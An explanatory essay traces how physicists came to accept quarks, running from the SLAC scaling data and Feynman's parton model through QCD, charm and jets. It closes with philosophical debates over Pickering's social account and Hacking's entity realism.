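Two "structure functions", W₁ and W₂, contain everything such an experiment can reveal about the proton. Each could in principle depend on ν and Q² in any combination. Bjorken, who worked at SLAC, had predicted that at high energies the product νW₂ would depend only on the ratio of ν to Q². A collision with Q² = 4 GeV² and ν = 6 GeV should then give the same νW₂ as one with Q² = 8 GeV² and ν = 12 GeV.

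Henry Kendall plotted the data this way in April 1968, at Bjorken's suggestion, and measurements from different energies fell close to a single curve, a pattern called scaling. Kendall remembers wondering whether Johann Balmer had felt the same when he first saw his formula match the colours of light that hydrogen emits. The result depended on an assumption. Breidenbach, Friedman and colleagues (1969) acknowledge in *Observed Behavior of Highly Inelastic Electron-Proton Scattering* that measurements at 6° and 10° could not separate W₁ from W₂, so the group had to assume something about their ratio to estimate W₂.

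Scaling would be strange if the proton's charge were spread smoothly through it. A smooth charge distribution has a size, and scattering should change noticeably once the electron can resolve details smaller than that size. If the scattering depends only on a ratio, the electron is probably hitting things with no size, or at least none the beam can resolve.

Bjorken had this physical picture before Feynman did. In 1966 he used Gell-Mann's algebra of currents to argue that inelastic scattering should be about as frequent as scattering from point charges. In lectures the following year, he described a proton made of point-like constituents. A proton moving past an observer at nearly the speed of light looks flattened, and its constituents hardly move within it, so an electron scatters from them one at a time. But Bjorken's 1968 derivation of scaling used formal methods that did not involve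 constituents, and many of the experimenters did not understand it.

### Feynman's derivation

In *Interview of Richard Feynman by Charles Weiner* (American Institute of Physics, 1973), Feynman describes struggling that summer with collisions between protons, in which both objects are complicated. He often dropped in at SLAC when he visited his sister nearby. On one visit the experimenters showed him their data on electrons hitting protons, where only one side of the collision was unknown because an electron is much simpler than a proton. They asked him why Bjorken, who was out of town, expected scaling, and he could not tell them. At two in the morning, awake in his motel, he realised that partons would explain it.

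The derivation starts from the same fast-moving proton that Bjorken had described. Relativity slows everything that happens inside it, so its partons have almost no time to affect one another while the electron passes. Feynman treated them as a beam of separate particles. He neglected their sideways motion, gave each a fraction x of the proton's momentum, and assumed the electron bounces off one parton as if the others were not there.

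The rest only requires keeping track of energy and momentum, which physicists combine into a list of four numbers called the four-momentum. To multiply two four-momenta, they multiply the energies and subtract the product of the momenta. The result is the same for every observer, however fast they are moving. A particle's four-momentum multiplied by itself gives its mass squared, in units where the speed of light is 1.

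Let P be the four-momentum of the proton, so that the parton has p = xP, and let q be the four-momentum that the electron passes to it. Q² is defined so that q·q = −Q². If the parton's mass is the same before and after the collision, then

(p + q)·(p + q) = p·p.

Multiplying this out gives 2p·q − Q² = 0, and substituting xP for p gives

2x(P·q) = Q².

Since P·q is the same for every observer, we can calculate it for one who sees the proton at rest. For that observer the proton has no momentum, and its energy is its mass M, so P·q = Mν. Therefore

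x = Q²/(2Mν).

The electron that went in with 14.9 GeV and came out at 10° with 8.9 GeV had Q² = 4 GeV² and ν = 6 GeV. The proton's mass is 0.938 GeV, so

x = 4/(2 × 0.938 × 6) ≈ 0.36.

The electron hit a parton carrying about 36% of the proton's momentum. If an electron instead bounces off the whole proton and leaves it intact, the same formula correctly gives x = 1.

To find how often each value of x occurs, let fᵢ(x) be the density of partons of type i, meaning that fᵢ(x) multiplied by a small interval of x is the number of partons whose share of the momentum lies in that interval. An electron's chance of scattering from a parton is proportional to the square of the parton's charge eᵢ. Adding up all the types gives

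F₂(x) = νW₂ = Σ eᵢ² x fᵢ(x).

A parton of charge +2/3 counts four times as much as one of charge −1/3, and a neutral parton does not count at all. Q² enters the right-hand side only through x, which is why the data show scaling.

The formula also connected the SLAC data with Feynman's earlier work. The measured F₂ did not fall towards zero at small x. Because the formula multiplies each density by x, the density of partons must grow roughly as 1/x. The experimenters pointed out to Feynman that his explanation needed a great many partons with very little momentum. He was delighted, because his work on proton collisions had already led him to suspect this. Some cosmic-ray data had worried him because they seemed to show a gap at low momentum, but he had decided that the gap was probably due to the small number of events.

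Feynman's contribution was to connect the physical picture with scaling and to recognise x as the struck parton's share of the proton's momentum. He also made the idea easy to use. Bjorken remembers "an easy, seductive language that everyone could understand", and physicists soon applied it to many other processes. The model did not explain why partons behaved as though they were free when something evidently held the proton together.

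### Measuring the spin of a parton

The model let experimenters find out what partons were like. In November 1968 Curtis Callan and David Gross showed how to find the partons' spin from a ratio called R. The photon that passes between the electron and the parton can be polarised across its direction of motion (transverse) or along it (longitudinal). R is how readily the proton absorbs longitudinal photons divided by how readily it absorbs transverse ones.

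The link between R and spin is easiest to see from a viewpoint in which the parton comes in along a line and goes straight back at the same speed. When a fast particle of spin 1/2 absorbs a photon, its spin keeps the same alignment relative to its direction of travel. Since that direction has reversed, its spin along the line must have changed from +1/2 to −1/2 or the other way round. A transverse photon can supply this change of one unit, but a longitudinal photon cannot, so partons of spin 1/2 should make R small. A parton of spin 0 has no spin to reverse and can absorb only longitudinal photons, so R would be very large.

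In the simplest version of the model, R = Q²/ν² if partons have spin 1/2. For the collision with Q² = 4 GeV² and ν = 6 GeV, R is 4/36, or about 0.11.

To measure R, the group had to compare collisions with the same Q² and ν at several angles, which meant changing the beam energy and extending the measurements to 18°, 26° and 34°. The first published value, in September 1970, was 0.2 ± 0.2. This agreed with spin 1/2 and was far too small for a proton whose charged partons all had spin 0, though it was too imprecise to exclude a few spin-0 partons. It also counted against vector meson dominance, which required R to be large and to grow with Q².

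Finding a small R did not show that partons were quarks, because protons and neutrons also have spin 1/2. Riordan notes that some theorists proposed that partons were "bare" nucleons and mesons. Other theories could still account for the general features of the data without partons, by describing the scattering through the exchange of whole families of hadrons.

### Gell-Mann's complaint

Gell-Mann thought physicists didn't need the new word. In the 1997 Web of Stories recording, he describes partons as a popularisation of Bjorken's ideas and objects to an "ugly word" with a Latin beginning and a Greek ending. He says Feynman meant quarks, antiquarks and gluons, and that it annoyed him that Feynman did not say so until later. But he thought the idea that constituents behave almost as if they were free when something hits them hard was very good, and he says it led to the confirmation of the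 quark picture.

When others proposed that partons were quarks, Feynman held back because he thought the idea might contradict itself, as he explains in the AIP interview. His model assumed that partons barely interacted with one another during a collision, but quarks never came out of hadrons, which suggested to him that the forces between them must be very strong.

Feynman was also unsure whether the quark model's successes were more than numerical coincidences. Theorists could adjust many quantities in the model, and when a prediction failed they could add another term. Around 1970 he and two younger colleagues, Finn Ravndal and Mark Kislinger, tried to find out. They treated quarks as if they were connected by springs, kept the number of adjustable quantities small, and compared the results with all the data they could, including data that did not fit. Feynman thought the equations were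 crude, but the comparison persuaded him that quarks probably had some reality.

Gell-Mann turned out to be right about what partons are. But in 1968 nobody had measured their spin or charges, so calling them quarks would have been a guess. It was better to use a name that didn't assume what they were.

The complaint is also hard to reconcile with Gell-Mann's position at the time. In his 1966 Berkeley talk he had called quarks "hypothetical and probably fictitious". If Feynman had called partons quarks in 1968, he would have been saying that SLAC's electrons were deflected by objects Gell-Mann himself doubted existed. The list of quarks, antiquarks and gluons also partly reflects hindsight, since Gell-Mann was still leaving out gluons in early 1971.

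### When would partons become real?

Feynman ended his 1972 book *Photon-Hadron Interactions* by considering whether partons exist, in a passage that Bjorken quotes. He called his results "a very tall house of cards" made of weak conjectures resting on one another. Even if they all held, he said, this would not prove that partons exist. Partons might be "unnecessary scaffolding" for results that could be reached without them. This was plausible because Bjorken had already derived scaling without mentioning constituents.

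But Feynman adds that partons would still have been a useful guide to what to expect. If they kept producing valid expectations, they would begin to become "real", "possibly as real as any other theoretical structure invented to ...".

This suggests a test of whether an unobserved thing is real. The longer it keeps leading to correct new predictions, the more seriously we should take it. By this standard, the small value of R is better evidence for partons than the high counts of 1968, because Callan and Gross worked out what to expect before anyone had measured R.

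Feynman had already tested his ideas in this way. Soon after his visit to SLAC he gave a talk at Berkeley about how collisions between hadrons should behave, without knowing most of the data. By his own account, he told his wife beforehand that the audience would know at once if he was wrong. Three experimenters asked him how some measured quantity should change with energy, and each time he correctly said that it should stay constant. A fourth said that his own result changed by a factor of 16 when the energy doubled, and Feynman told him that this was an experimental error. The man had in fact described his measurement incorrectly, and the correct version fitted Feynman's prediction. Still, after only three successes, Feynman had been willing to dismiss an apparent failure.

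Gell-Mann's method was to abstract relations from a model and then discard the model. Feynman sometimes worked in a similar way. Bjorken points out that Feynman's first journal article on the subject never mentions partons, and it presents its conclusions as following "almost independently of a model". The two men differed over whether to keep the model afterwards. Gell-Mann's relations were safer without the model, but the model could be used to predict things the relations did not cover. For instance, the densities fᵢ(x) describe only the proton, so they should apply when a neutrino hits it as well as when an electron does. If a model keeps making correct predictions of this kind, discarding it becomes harder to justify.

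The criterion can still mislead. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a theory of light as waves in an invisible medium, the ether. The theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which seemed absurd until François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Physicists continued to use the ether as a guide for most of the century, and by Feynman's standard it was becoming real. Then experimenters failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, and physicists eventually dropped the ether but kept the waves. Feynman's wording allows for this, because he said only that such a thing begins to become real.

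Feynman is also cautious about what "real" means. He compares partons with other theoretical structures without saying how real those are, so an instrumentalist, who thinks that electrons too are only a useful device, could accept his criterion. We can use it to decide when to give partons the same standing as the rest of physics, which was what physicists were arguing about.

Gell-Mann later said that "real" had meant able to come out of a hadron. In February 1973, Feynman told an interviewer that whether protons are made of quarks is a separate question from whether anyone can isolate a quark, and that experiments like those at SLAC could answer the first without answering the second. He thought then that the first was still open. A year later, in *Structure of the Proton*, Feynman (1974) wrote that protons "seem to be made of simpler elements called quarks", although nobody had ever seen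 a quark by itself.

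## What convinced physicists that quarks exist when none was ever isolated?

The simplest way to show that quarks exist would have been to find one by itself, and a free quark should be easy to recognise. The density of the trail that a fast particle leaves in a detector depends on the square of its charge, so a particle with a third of the proton's charge leaves a trail one-ninth as dense. At least one kind of free quark should also never decay. Total electric charge never changes, so a particle with a fractional charge cannot decay into ordinary particles alone, and the lightest such particle has no lighter one to decay into. If cosmic rays had ever knocked quarks out of atoms, some should still be in rocks and sea water.

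### Searches for free quarks

Physicists looked for free quarks at accelerators, in cosmic rays and in ordinary matter, but by the late 1960s they had found none. Riordan (2003) recalls in *Science Fashions and Scientific Fact* that this made Gell-Mann's doubts that quarks were real seem right.

In 1977 George LaRue, William Fairbank and Arthur Hebard at Stanford University reported that they had found fractional charges. They cooled niobium spheres about a quarter of a millimetre across until they became superconducting, floated them in a magnetic field, and pushed them back and forth with an alternating electric field. The size of the motion gave the charge. They then added or removed electrons one at a time to bring the charge as close to zero as possible. A sphere of ordinary matter should reach exactly zero, but two of their eight spheres stopped about a third of an electron's charge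 away from it. The group reported more cases in 1981. (The experiment later became famous among philosophers because Ian Hacking based an argument about electrons on it.)

Other groups could not reproduce the result. Giacomo Morpurgo's group in Genoa floated small pieces of steel, found no fractional charges, and showed that magnetic forces on a tilted sample could imitate one. A British group tested several times as much niobium as Stanford had and also found none. Luis Alvarez suggested that the Stanford group add an unknown number to its data and remove it only after finishing the analysis, so that nobody could bias the analysis towards thirds. The resulting values were not thirds, and the group published no further discoveries.

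The limits are now much tighter. In 2002 Martin Perl's group at SLAC reported that 70 milligrams of silicone oil, tested as millions of tiny drops, contained fewer than about 70 fractionally charged particles per gram. Fractional charges on two of the eight Stanford spheres would mean more than two thousand per gram of niobium. Accelerators, including CERN's Large Hadron Collider, have not produced a free quark either.

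### Measuring charge inside the proton

Electrons can measure the charges of quarks that never come out. In the parton model, each constituent contributes to the structure function F₂ in proportion to its charge squared. Let u(x) and d(x) be the densities of up and down quarks in a proton that carry a share x of its momentum. A neutron has the two the other way round. Leaving out strange quarks, and counting antiquarks together with quarks,

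proton: F₂ = x(4u + d)/9,

neutron: F₂ = x(u + 4d)/9.

The neutron's value divided by the proton's is therefore (u + 4d)/(4u + d). This ratio is always at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 if the proton has only up quarks at that x. If the charges were 1 and 0 instead of 2/3 and −1/3, the ratio would be d/u and could fall to zero.

The SLAC-MIT group measured how neutrons scatter electrons by using deuterium, whose nucleus is a proton and a neutron, and accounting for the proton's contribution. The ratio of neutron to proton scattering fell from about 1 at small x to about 0.3 near x = 0.85. This agreed with the quark charges and ruled out theories in which protons and neutrons should scatter high-energy electrons equally.

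Neutrinos provided another test because they have no electric charge and scatter through the weak force, which treats up and down quarks alike. For the average of a proton and a neutron,

electrons: F₂ = (5/18) x(u + d),

neutrinos: F₂ = x(u + d).

The ratio 5/18, which Llewellyn Smith derived around 1970, is the average of 4/9 and 1/9. Experimenters at CERN tested it with Gargamelle, a large chamber of heavy liquid in which charged particles left trails of bubbles. In 1972 their neutrino results, divided by SLAC's electron results, gave 3.4 ± 0.7. The predicted value was 18/5, or 3.6, whereas charges of 1 and 0 would have given 2.

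This was less decisive than it looks, because the uncertainty was large and some versions of the rival theory, vector meson dominance, also predicted 5/18. But David Gross and Llewellyn Smith had shown that comparing neutrino and antineutrino data gives the number of quarks minus the number of antiquarks in a proton or neutron, which should be 3. Gargamelle's data gave 3.2 ± 0.6.

### The missing momentum

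The area under F₂ shows how much of the proton's momentum the charged constituents carry. Each type contributes its share of the momentum multiplied by its charge squared. If a proton were only two up quarks and a down quark, each with a third of the momentum on average, the area would be

(4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 1/3.

A proton might also contain a "sea" of short-lived quark-antiquark pairs. If the sea had equal numbers of up, down and strange pairs and carried all the momentum, the area would be the average squared charge of the three types, which is 2/9, or about 0.22. For a proton with both ingredients, the area should fall between 2/9 and 1/3. SLAC measured 0.18, which is below that range.

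Llewellyn Smith suggested that the proton also had neutral constituents, possibly the gluons that hold the quarks together, which would carry momentum without deflecting electrons. Neutrinos made it possible to check this without knowing the quarks' electric charges. The check mattered because one could reasonably have objected that he was inventing a particle to save a failed prediction. If quarks and antiquarks carried all the momentum, the area under the neutrino version of F₂ would be 1. From the limited data of 1971, Llewellyn Smith estimated that neutral constituents carried at least 0.52 ± 0.38 of the momentum, which was too uncertain to rule out zero. Gargamelle then measured the area as 0.49 ± 0.07, so quarks and antiquarks carried only about half of the momentum.

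### Counting colours

Theorists had given quarks three colours so that three otherwise identical quarks could share a state without violating the exclusion principle. If colour was more than a device for satisfying that principle, the number three should appear elsewhere, and it did in the rate at which the neutral pion decays into two photons. The up and down quarks contribute to this decay with opposite signs, in proportion to their squared charges, which gives 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3 for each colour. The decay rate depends on the square of the total over all colours, so three colours make the decay nine times as fast as one.

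Physicists express decay rates as energies. The predicted rate is about 0.9 electronvolts if quarks come in one colour and 7.8 if they come in three, and the measured rate is 7.8. In 1969, Stephen Adler, John Bell and Roman Jackiw worked out the quantum effect that makes this calculation reliable.

Colour also affects what happens when an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) annihilate. The energy can turn into a quark and an antiquark, which become hadrons, or into a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The rate of producing each type of quark, divided by the rate of producing muon pairs, is the quark's charge squared times the number of colours. The table includes charm (charge +2/3) and bottom (−1/3), two quarks discovered in the 1970s that appear only at higher energies.

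| Total energy (GeV) | Quarks produced | Ratio with one colour | Ratio with three colours | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | up, down, strange | 0.67 | 2 | about 2.2 |
| 7–10 | also charm | 1.11 | 3.33 | about 3.5 |
| 20–35 | also bottom | 1.22 | 3.67 | about 3.9 |

The measured values are slightly higher than the simple prediction because the quarks sometimes emit gluons, and theorists can calculate this correction.

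### A force that weakens at short distances

None of this explained how quarks could be nearly free when an electron hit them and yet never escape. Feynman had hesitated to call his partons quarks for this reason. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the 1973 theory of coloured quarks and gluons, explained it.

In electromagnetism, charged particles interact by exchanging photons. Photons have no charge themselves, so two beams of light pass through each other almost undisturbed. Gluons do carry colour and therefore also act on one another, as Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, calculated what this does to the strength of the force. To a first approximation, the strength in a collision of hardness Q² is

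αₛ = 12π / [(33 − 2n) ln(Q²/Λ²)],

where n is the number of quark types involved and Λ is an energy of a few hundred MeV that has to come from experiment. As Q² grows, the logarithm grows and the force gets weaker.

The two terms in the bracket have opposite effects. The −2n comes from pairs of quarks and antiquarks that briefly appear around a colour charge and partly screen it, which makes the charge appear stronger at shorter distances. A similar effect occurs in electromagnetism. The 33 comes from gluons, which spread the colour out and make the charge appear weaker at shorter distances. Since there are only six types of quark, the gluon effect is larger, and the charge appears weaker overall at shorter distances. Experiments find that αₛ falls from about 0.33 at 1.8 GeV to 0.118 at 91 GeV.

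QCD also predicted small departures from scaling. At higher Q², what looked like one quark may turn out to be a quark and a gluon that share its momentum. The quarks' momentum should therefore shift towards smaller x slowly, at a rate the theory specifies. Experimenters at SLAC first saw such a shift in 1975, and the HERA collider in Hamburg later measured it from Q² of about 1 GeV² to more than 10,000 GeV². These departures would have counted against the parton model on its own, but they supported quarks because theorists had calculated them beforehand.

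The formula stops working at distances about the size of a proton, where the force is strong. At these distances, physicists use computers to simulate QCD on a grid of points in space and time, a method Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974. In 2008 one group used three measured hadron masses to fix the inputs and calculated a mass of 936 MeV for the proton and neutron, with an uncertainty of about 33 MeV. The measured average is 939 MeV.

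The theory also removed Gell-Mann's objection that concrete quarks would have to be very heavy. In QCD the up and down quarks have masses of only a few MeV, and almost all the proton's mass comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside it. Confinement explains why nobody sees a free quark, so quarks don't need to be heavy.

### Has anyone proved confinement?

Nobody has proved confinement from the equations of QCD. The evidence for it comes from the failed searches and from simulations. In simulations without light quarks, the energy needed to separate a heavy quark from its antiquark keeps growing with distance, by about 1 GeV for each proton's width. In the real world, a new quark and antiquark appear before the distance gets very large.

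Until late 2026, nobody had proved that a theory like QCD exists in the mathematical sense, which requires an exact definition that satisfies a consistent set of axioms. Physicists seldom worried about this because they work with well-tested approximations and simulations, as 4gravitons points out in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026). QCD belongs to a class called Yang–Mills theories, named after the physicists who introduced them in 1954. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

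OpenAI's models have proved the existence part for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. A committee chaired by David Gross checked whether the computer-verified theorem was the one OpenAI had announced in October. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the original formal statement was "a bit too weak", so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also say that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. OpenAI's October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also covers the existence of QCD. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, which it had not assessed.

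The mass gap remains unproved, as Antipov noted on 1 December. Proving that the theory exists would not establish quark confinement, which is a separate claim. Physicists accepted quarks decades before any of this mathematics was available, so their acceptance did not depend on a proof.

### Charm

In November 1974 two groups announced the same new meson, now called the J/psi. Samuel Ting's group at Brookhaven fired protons at beryllium and found an excess of electron-positron pairs with a combined mass of 3.1 GeV. Burton Richter's group collided electrons with positrons at SLAC's SPEAR collider and found that hadron production rose about a hundredfold at 3.1 GeV. The narrow width of this peak implied that the meson lived roughly a thousand times longer than a hadron of that mass normally would.

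A fourth quark explained this the same way Zweig had explained the phi. If the J/psi is a charm quark and its antiparticle, it would naturally decay into two mesons that each contain one of them. But the lightest such mesons have masses of about 1,865 MeV each, so two of them are heavier than the J/psi, at 3,097 MeV. The charm quark and antiquark have to destroy each other instead. In QCD they do this mainly by turning into three gluons, at a distance so short that the force is fairly weak, which makes the decay slow. Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had already proposed charm in 1970 to explain why certain kaon decays are so rare.

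Charm also solved a problem with electron-positron annihilation. Measurements in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then at SPEAR had found more than twice as many hadrons as three types of coloured quark should produce, and the rate stayed constant when it should have fallen as the energy rose. The machines had reached the energy at which charm quarks begin to appear. At almost the same energy they had begun to produce the tau, another heavy relative of the electron, and some of its decays added to the hadron count.

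In the first few months after the J/psi was discovered, theorists considered whether it might be a hadron with uncancelled colour or a carrier of the weak force, as well as whether it contained a fourth quark, charm. Riordan, who worked on the SLAC-MIT experiments, writes that the particle "could be explained only by postulating a fourth quark", which is too strong for those months. The charm explanation required mesons with a single charm quark, and SPEAR found them in 1976. Riordan dates the collapse of opposition to quarks to the same year.

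### Jets and the top quark

Gluons took slightly longer to establish. The earlier evidence for them was that the quarks in a proton carried only part of its momentum. When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart and each turn into a narrow spray of hadrons called a jet. If one of them emits an energetic gluon, the gluon should produce a third jet. In 1979 experimenters at the PETRA collider in Hamburg, starting with the TASSO group, found events with three jets. The angles between the jets also favoured a gluon spin of 1, which QCD requires, over a spin of 0.

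The closest thing to a bare quark is the top quark, which experimenters at Fermilab discovered in 1995. It has about 184 times the mass of a proton and lasts about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, which is too short for it to form an ordinary hadron. It decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, a carrier of the weak force. The directions of the decay products reveal how the top quark was spinning, which forming a hadron would normally have obscured.

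The strong force still acts on top quarks during their short lives. In 2025 the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider reported more top-antitop pairs than expected near the lowest energy at which a pair can appear. The excess was about 1% of all top pairs produced, and a second experiment, ATLAS, found an excess of nearly the same size. QCD predicts such an excess if a slow-moving top and antitop attract each other and almost form a bound state before one of them decays. A new particle of about the same mass as the pair could produce a similar excess, so the explanation is not yet settled.

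### Results that pointed the other way

Meanwhile, several experiments seemed to refute quarks. In 1965 a group at CERN reported a dip in the middle of the peak for a meson called the A2, as though it were two mesons with nearly the same mass. The quark model allowed only one. By 1967, after improving the apparatus, the group put the effect at six standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about twice in a billion tries. Other experiments found the dip at three standard deviations or less, and it eventually went away.

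In the mid-1970s a neutrino experiment at Fermilab found the "high-y anomaly", where y is the share of its energy that a neutrino or antineutrino passes to the hadrons. When an antineutrino hits a quark, their spins make large transfers of energy rare, and the frequency should fall as (1 − y)². The experiment found too many antineutrinos that had lost most of their energy, which suggested that the quark picture was wrong or needed new constituents. In 1977 a CERN experiment with more data found no such excess.

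A large number of standard deviations rules out chance, but not a fault in the apparatus or in the selection of the data. Anyone who trusted each striking result as it came would have given up the quark model in 1967 and believed in free quarks in 1977. Ignoring every result that disagreed with the theory would also have been a mistake, because the excess in electron-positron annihilation was real. Other measurements confirmed it, unlike the results of 1967 and 1977, and charm then explained both the excess and the J/psi.

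### Was accepting quarks a social choice?

Andrew Pickering, a particle physicist who became a sociologist of science, argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that the evidence never forced physicists to accept quarks, because they could always have changed a theory to fit the data or questioned the data. When nobody found free quarks, for example, physicists kept the idea and supposed that something confined the quarks.

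Pickering also argued that theory and experiment had shaped each other. Most collisions between hadrons are glancing, and in the 1960s most experimenters studied these. During the 1970s they increasingly built detectors to select the rare violent collisions, which quark theorists knew how to calculate. The new data gave theorists more to do, and their calculations suggested further experiments. Physicists joined in because the work gave them productive ways to use the skills they already had. In Pickering's view, different choices could have led to a different physics that worked equally well.

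One of Pickering's main examples concerns the weak force. In 1976 and 1977, groups in Oxford and Seattle looked for a small difference between left and right in how bismuth atoms affect light. The leading theory predicted one, but they did not find it. In 1978 an experiment at SLAC found a similar difference in the scattering of electrons, and physicists sided with SLAC. Pickering saw this as a decision to trust the experiment that agreed with the theory. The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin replied that there were good reasons to trust the SLAC result more. The SLAC group had checked that the effect changed as expected when they altered the electrons' spin, while the bismuth experiments had trouble with unstable apparatus and uncertain atomic calculations. Later bismuth experiments did find the effect.

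Steven Weinberg, one of the creators of that theory, gave a more general reply in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He compared physicists to mountain climbers. Social pressures may influence climbers' arguments about the best route, but in the end they either reach the summit or don't. Riordan likewise credits experiments with reviving the idea of quarks when it was nearly forgotten and most theorists preferred other ideas.

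Pickering is right that physicists redirected their effort towards phenomena that quarks could explain, and even now QCD cannot directly predict most of what happens in glancing collisions. He is also right that they believed in confinement before they could derive it. But neither point explains why largely unrelated measurements gave the same quark charges and the same number of colours. His account has particular trouble with the neutral pion, because its decay involves no violent collision and experimenters had roughly measured its lifetime by 1963, before anyone had proposed quarks or colour.

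## Does the ability to manipulate something show that it is real?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that being able to manipulate something shows that it is real. He got the idea from the Stanford search for free quarks, when a friend told him how the experimenters changed the charge on a niobium sphere. They sprayed it with positrons to increase the charge or electrons to decrease it. In *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, Sidzińska quotes his conclusion about the positrons and electrons: "if you can spray them then they are real". Philosophers call this view entity realism.

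### Tools and theories

Hacking wanted to believe in electrons without believing any complete theory of them. Realists often argue that scientific theories must be roughly true because they work so well. The philosopher Larry Laudan answered with a long list of theories that had worked well and turned out to be false. Hacking replied that tools can keep working after theories change. His main example was PEGGY II, the source of polarised electrons for a 1978 experiment at SLAC. Its builders relied on what Hacking called "home truths" about electrons, such as their charge and spin, and used the electrons to study something else, the weak force. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, Hacking describes such entities as "instruments not for thinking but for doing". PEGGY II would still work if physicists had to rewrite the theory of the electron.

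The Stanford experimenters used electrons to look for quarks, so by Hacking's criterion their experiment was a reason to believe in electrons but not in quarks. Even a confirmed fractional charge would not have met that criterion until someone used the charge to investigate something else.

This doesn't count against quarks, because Hacking's defenders treat manipulation as sufficient for being real but not necessary. But the criterion has little to do with why physicists accepted quarks, since most of their evidence came from measuring quarks rather than using them. In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller notes that entity realism also leaves out neutrinos, bosons and black holes. Neutrinos are an odd omission, because physicists at CERN were using beams of them in the early 1970s to measure the momentum of quarks.

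One could argue that physicists now use the contents of protons as tools too. Most Higgs bosons made at the Large Hadron Collider come from two gluons, one from each colliding proton. But the operators steer only the protons, and physicists need QCD to conclude that the Higgs bosons came from gluons.

### Is there an inference behind the spraying?

A court that finds a defendant's fingerprints at the scene of a crime may infer guilt because guilt explains the evidence best. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Some apply it to science as a whole and argue that theories succeed because they are true. Critics say this is circular because it assumes that a good explanation in terms of unobserved things is likely to be true, which is what they doubt.

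Hacking thought he had avoided this problem. The builders of PEGGY II took the existence of electrons for granted when they designed the machine, rather than inferring it from the machine's success.

Reiner and Pierson (1995), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, reply that Hacking's argument depends on inference to the best explanation as much as any other. At Stanford, for instance, the experimenters saw a sphere move differently after they had exposed it to a source. The claim that electrons had left the source and landed on the sphere explains what they saw. Reiner and Pierson add that even if we grant that something unobserved changed the sphere, we need a second inference to conclude that it was one kind of thing, "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds".

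People can reliably control a process while misunderstanding how it works. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal gives off a substance called phlogiston when it burns, and that heating the resulting ash with charcoal puts the phlogiston back. Heating the ash with charcoal does turn it back into metal, but chemists now attribute this to the charcoal removing oxygen from the ash.

Sidzińska defends Hacking by reading him as a follower of the pragmatist John Dewey, who held that knowledge consists in successful practice rather than accurate description. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache already treats ibuprofen as real and doesn't need an argument that it is. People can also manipulate something successfully without an exact idea of what it is. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis got doctors to wash their hands, and fewer women died after childbirth. He knew nothing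 about the bacteria they were washing off, which he called "cadaveric particles".

This is a reasonable defence of the belief that something is there. Sidzińska accepts, however, that manipulation shows only that we are affecting some entity or entities, not which ones. In the early 1970s, many physicists accepted partons but disagreed about what they were, and entity realism doesn't help to answer that question.

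### Why coloured quarks need a theory

Massimi (2004), in *Non-defensible Middle Ground for Experimental Realism*, argues that experiments alone cannot justify belief in coloured quarks. An entity realist starts with an experimental effect and believes in whatever caused it. But several entities could have caused the effects that physicists attribute to coloured quarks, and the data fit all of them equally well. Physicists can choose between these entities only by first choosing between the theories that describe them. Believing in coloured quarks therefore means believing much of the theory that describes them, and entity realism becomes ordinary scientific realism.

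Han and Nambu's quarks, with their whole-number charges, illustrate the problem. The charges depend on colour. An up quark has a charge of 1 in two of its colours and 0 in the third, and a down quark has 0 in two colours and −1 in the third. The averages are

up: (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3,

down: (0 + 0 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

When an electron hits a quark, the two normally exchange a single photon. If the collision produces only hadrons whose colours cancel, the result depends on the average charge. Han and Nambu's quarks then give the same ratio of 5/18 between electron and neutrino scattering as quarks with fractional charges. They even give the same decay rate for the neutral pion, which depends on the difference between the squared charges of up and down quarks, added up over the colours:

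fractional charges: 3 × (4/9 − 1/9) = 1,

whole-number charges: (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0 + 1) = 1.

So these measurements establish charges of 2/3 and −1/3 only if we assume that a quark has the same charge in every colour, as it does in QCD.

Other measurements can distinguish the two theories. When two photons collide and produce an up quark and its antiquark, the rate is proportional to the square of the average squared charge. This average is 4/9 for fractional charges and 2/3 for whole-number ones, so Han and Nambu's theory predicts (2/3)²/(4/9)² = 2.25 times as many such events, again assuming that the colours cancel. Experiments have mostly favoured fractional charges.

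Massimi is right that nobody could justify belief in coloured quarks without a theory, but some claims about quarks need much less theory than others. One can conclude that the proton contains small objects of spin 1/2 from the parton model and a measurement of R, but to conclude that these objects have three colours and fractional charges, one must rule out rival theories like Han and Nambu's. Physicists didn't have to choose a theory before looking at any evidence, because they could look for experiments where the rival theories predicted different results. Her argument is a serious problem for someone who wants to believe in quarks and stay neutral about QCD, but not much of a problem for someone who accepts both.

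### Spraying holes

The objections so far suggest that we may manipulate something without being sure what it is. Gelfert (2003) argues in *Manipulative success and the unreal* that we can also manipulate things that are not entities.

His first example is the transistor. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor, a material that conducts less well than a metal. One of their metal contacts ended up in the wrong place, and the device began to amplify, but only when they reversed the voltage they had planned to use. It behaved as though positive particles, rather than electrons, were entering the material.

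Physicists call these apparent particles holes. A hole is a place where an electron is missing. If a row of theatre seats is full except for the seat at the left end, and each person in turn moves one seat to the left, the empty seat travels to the right. A hole travels through a crystal in a similar way. It seems to have a positive charge because the crystal's nuclei are positively charged, and the missing electron no longer cancels part of that charge.

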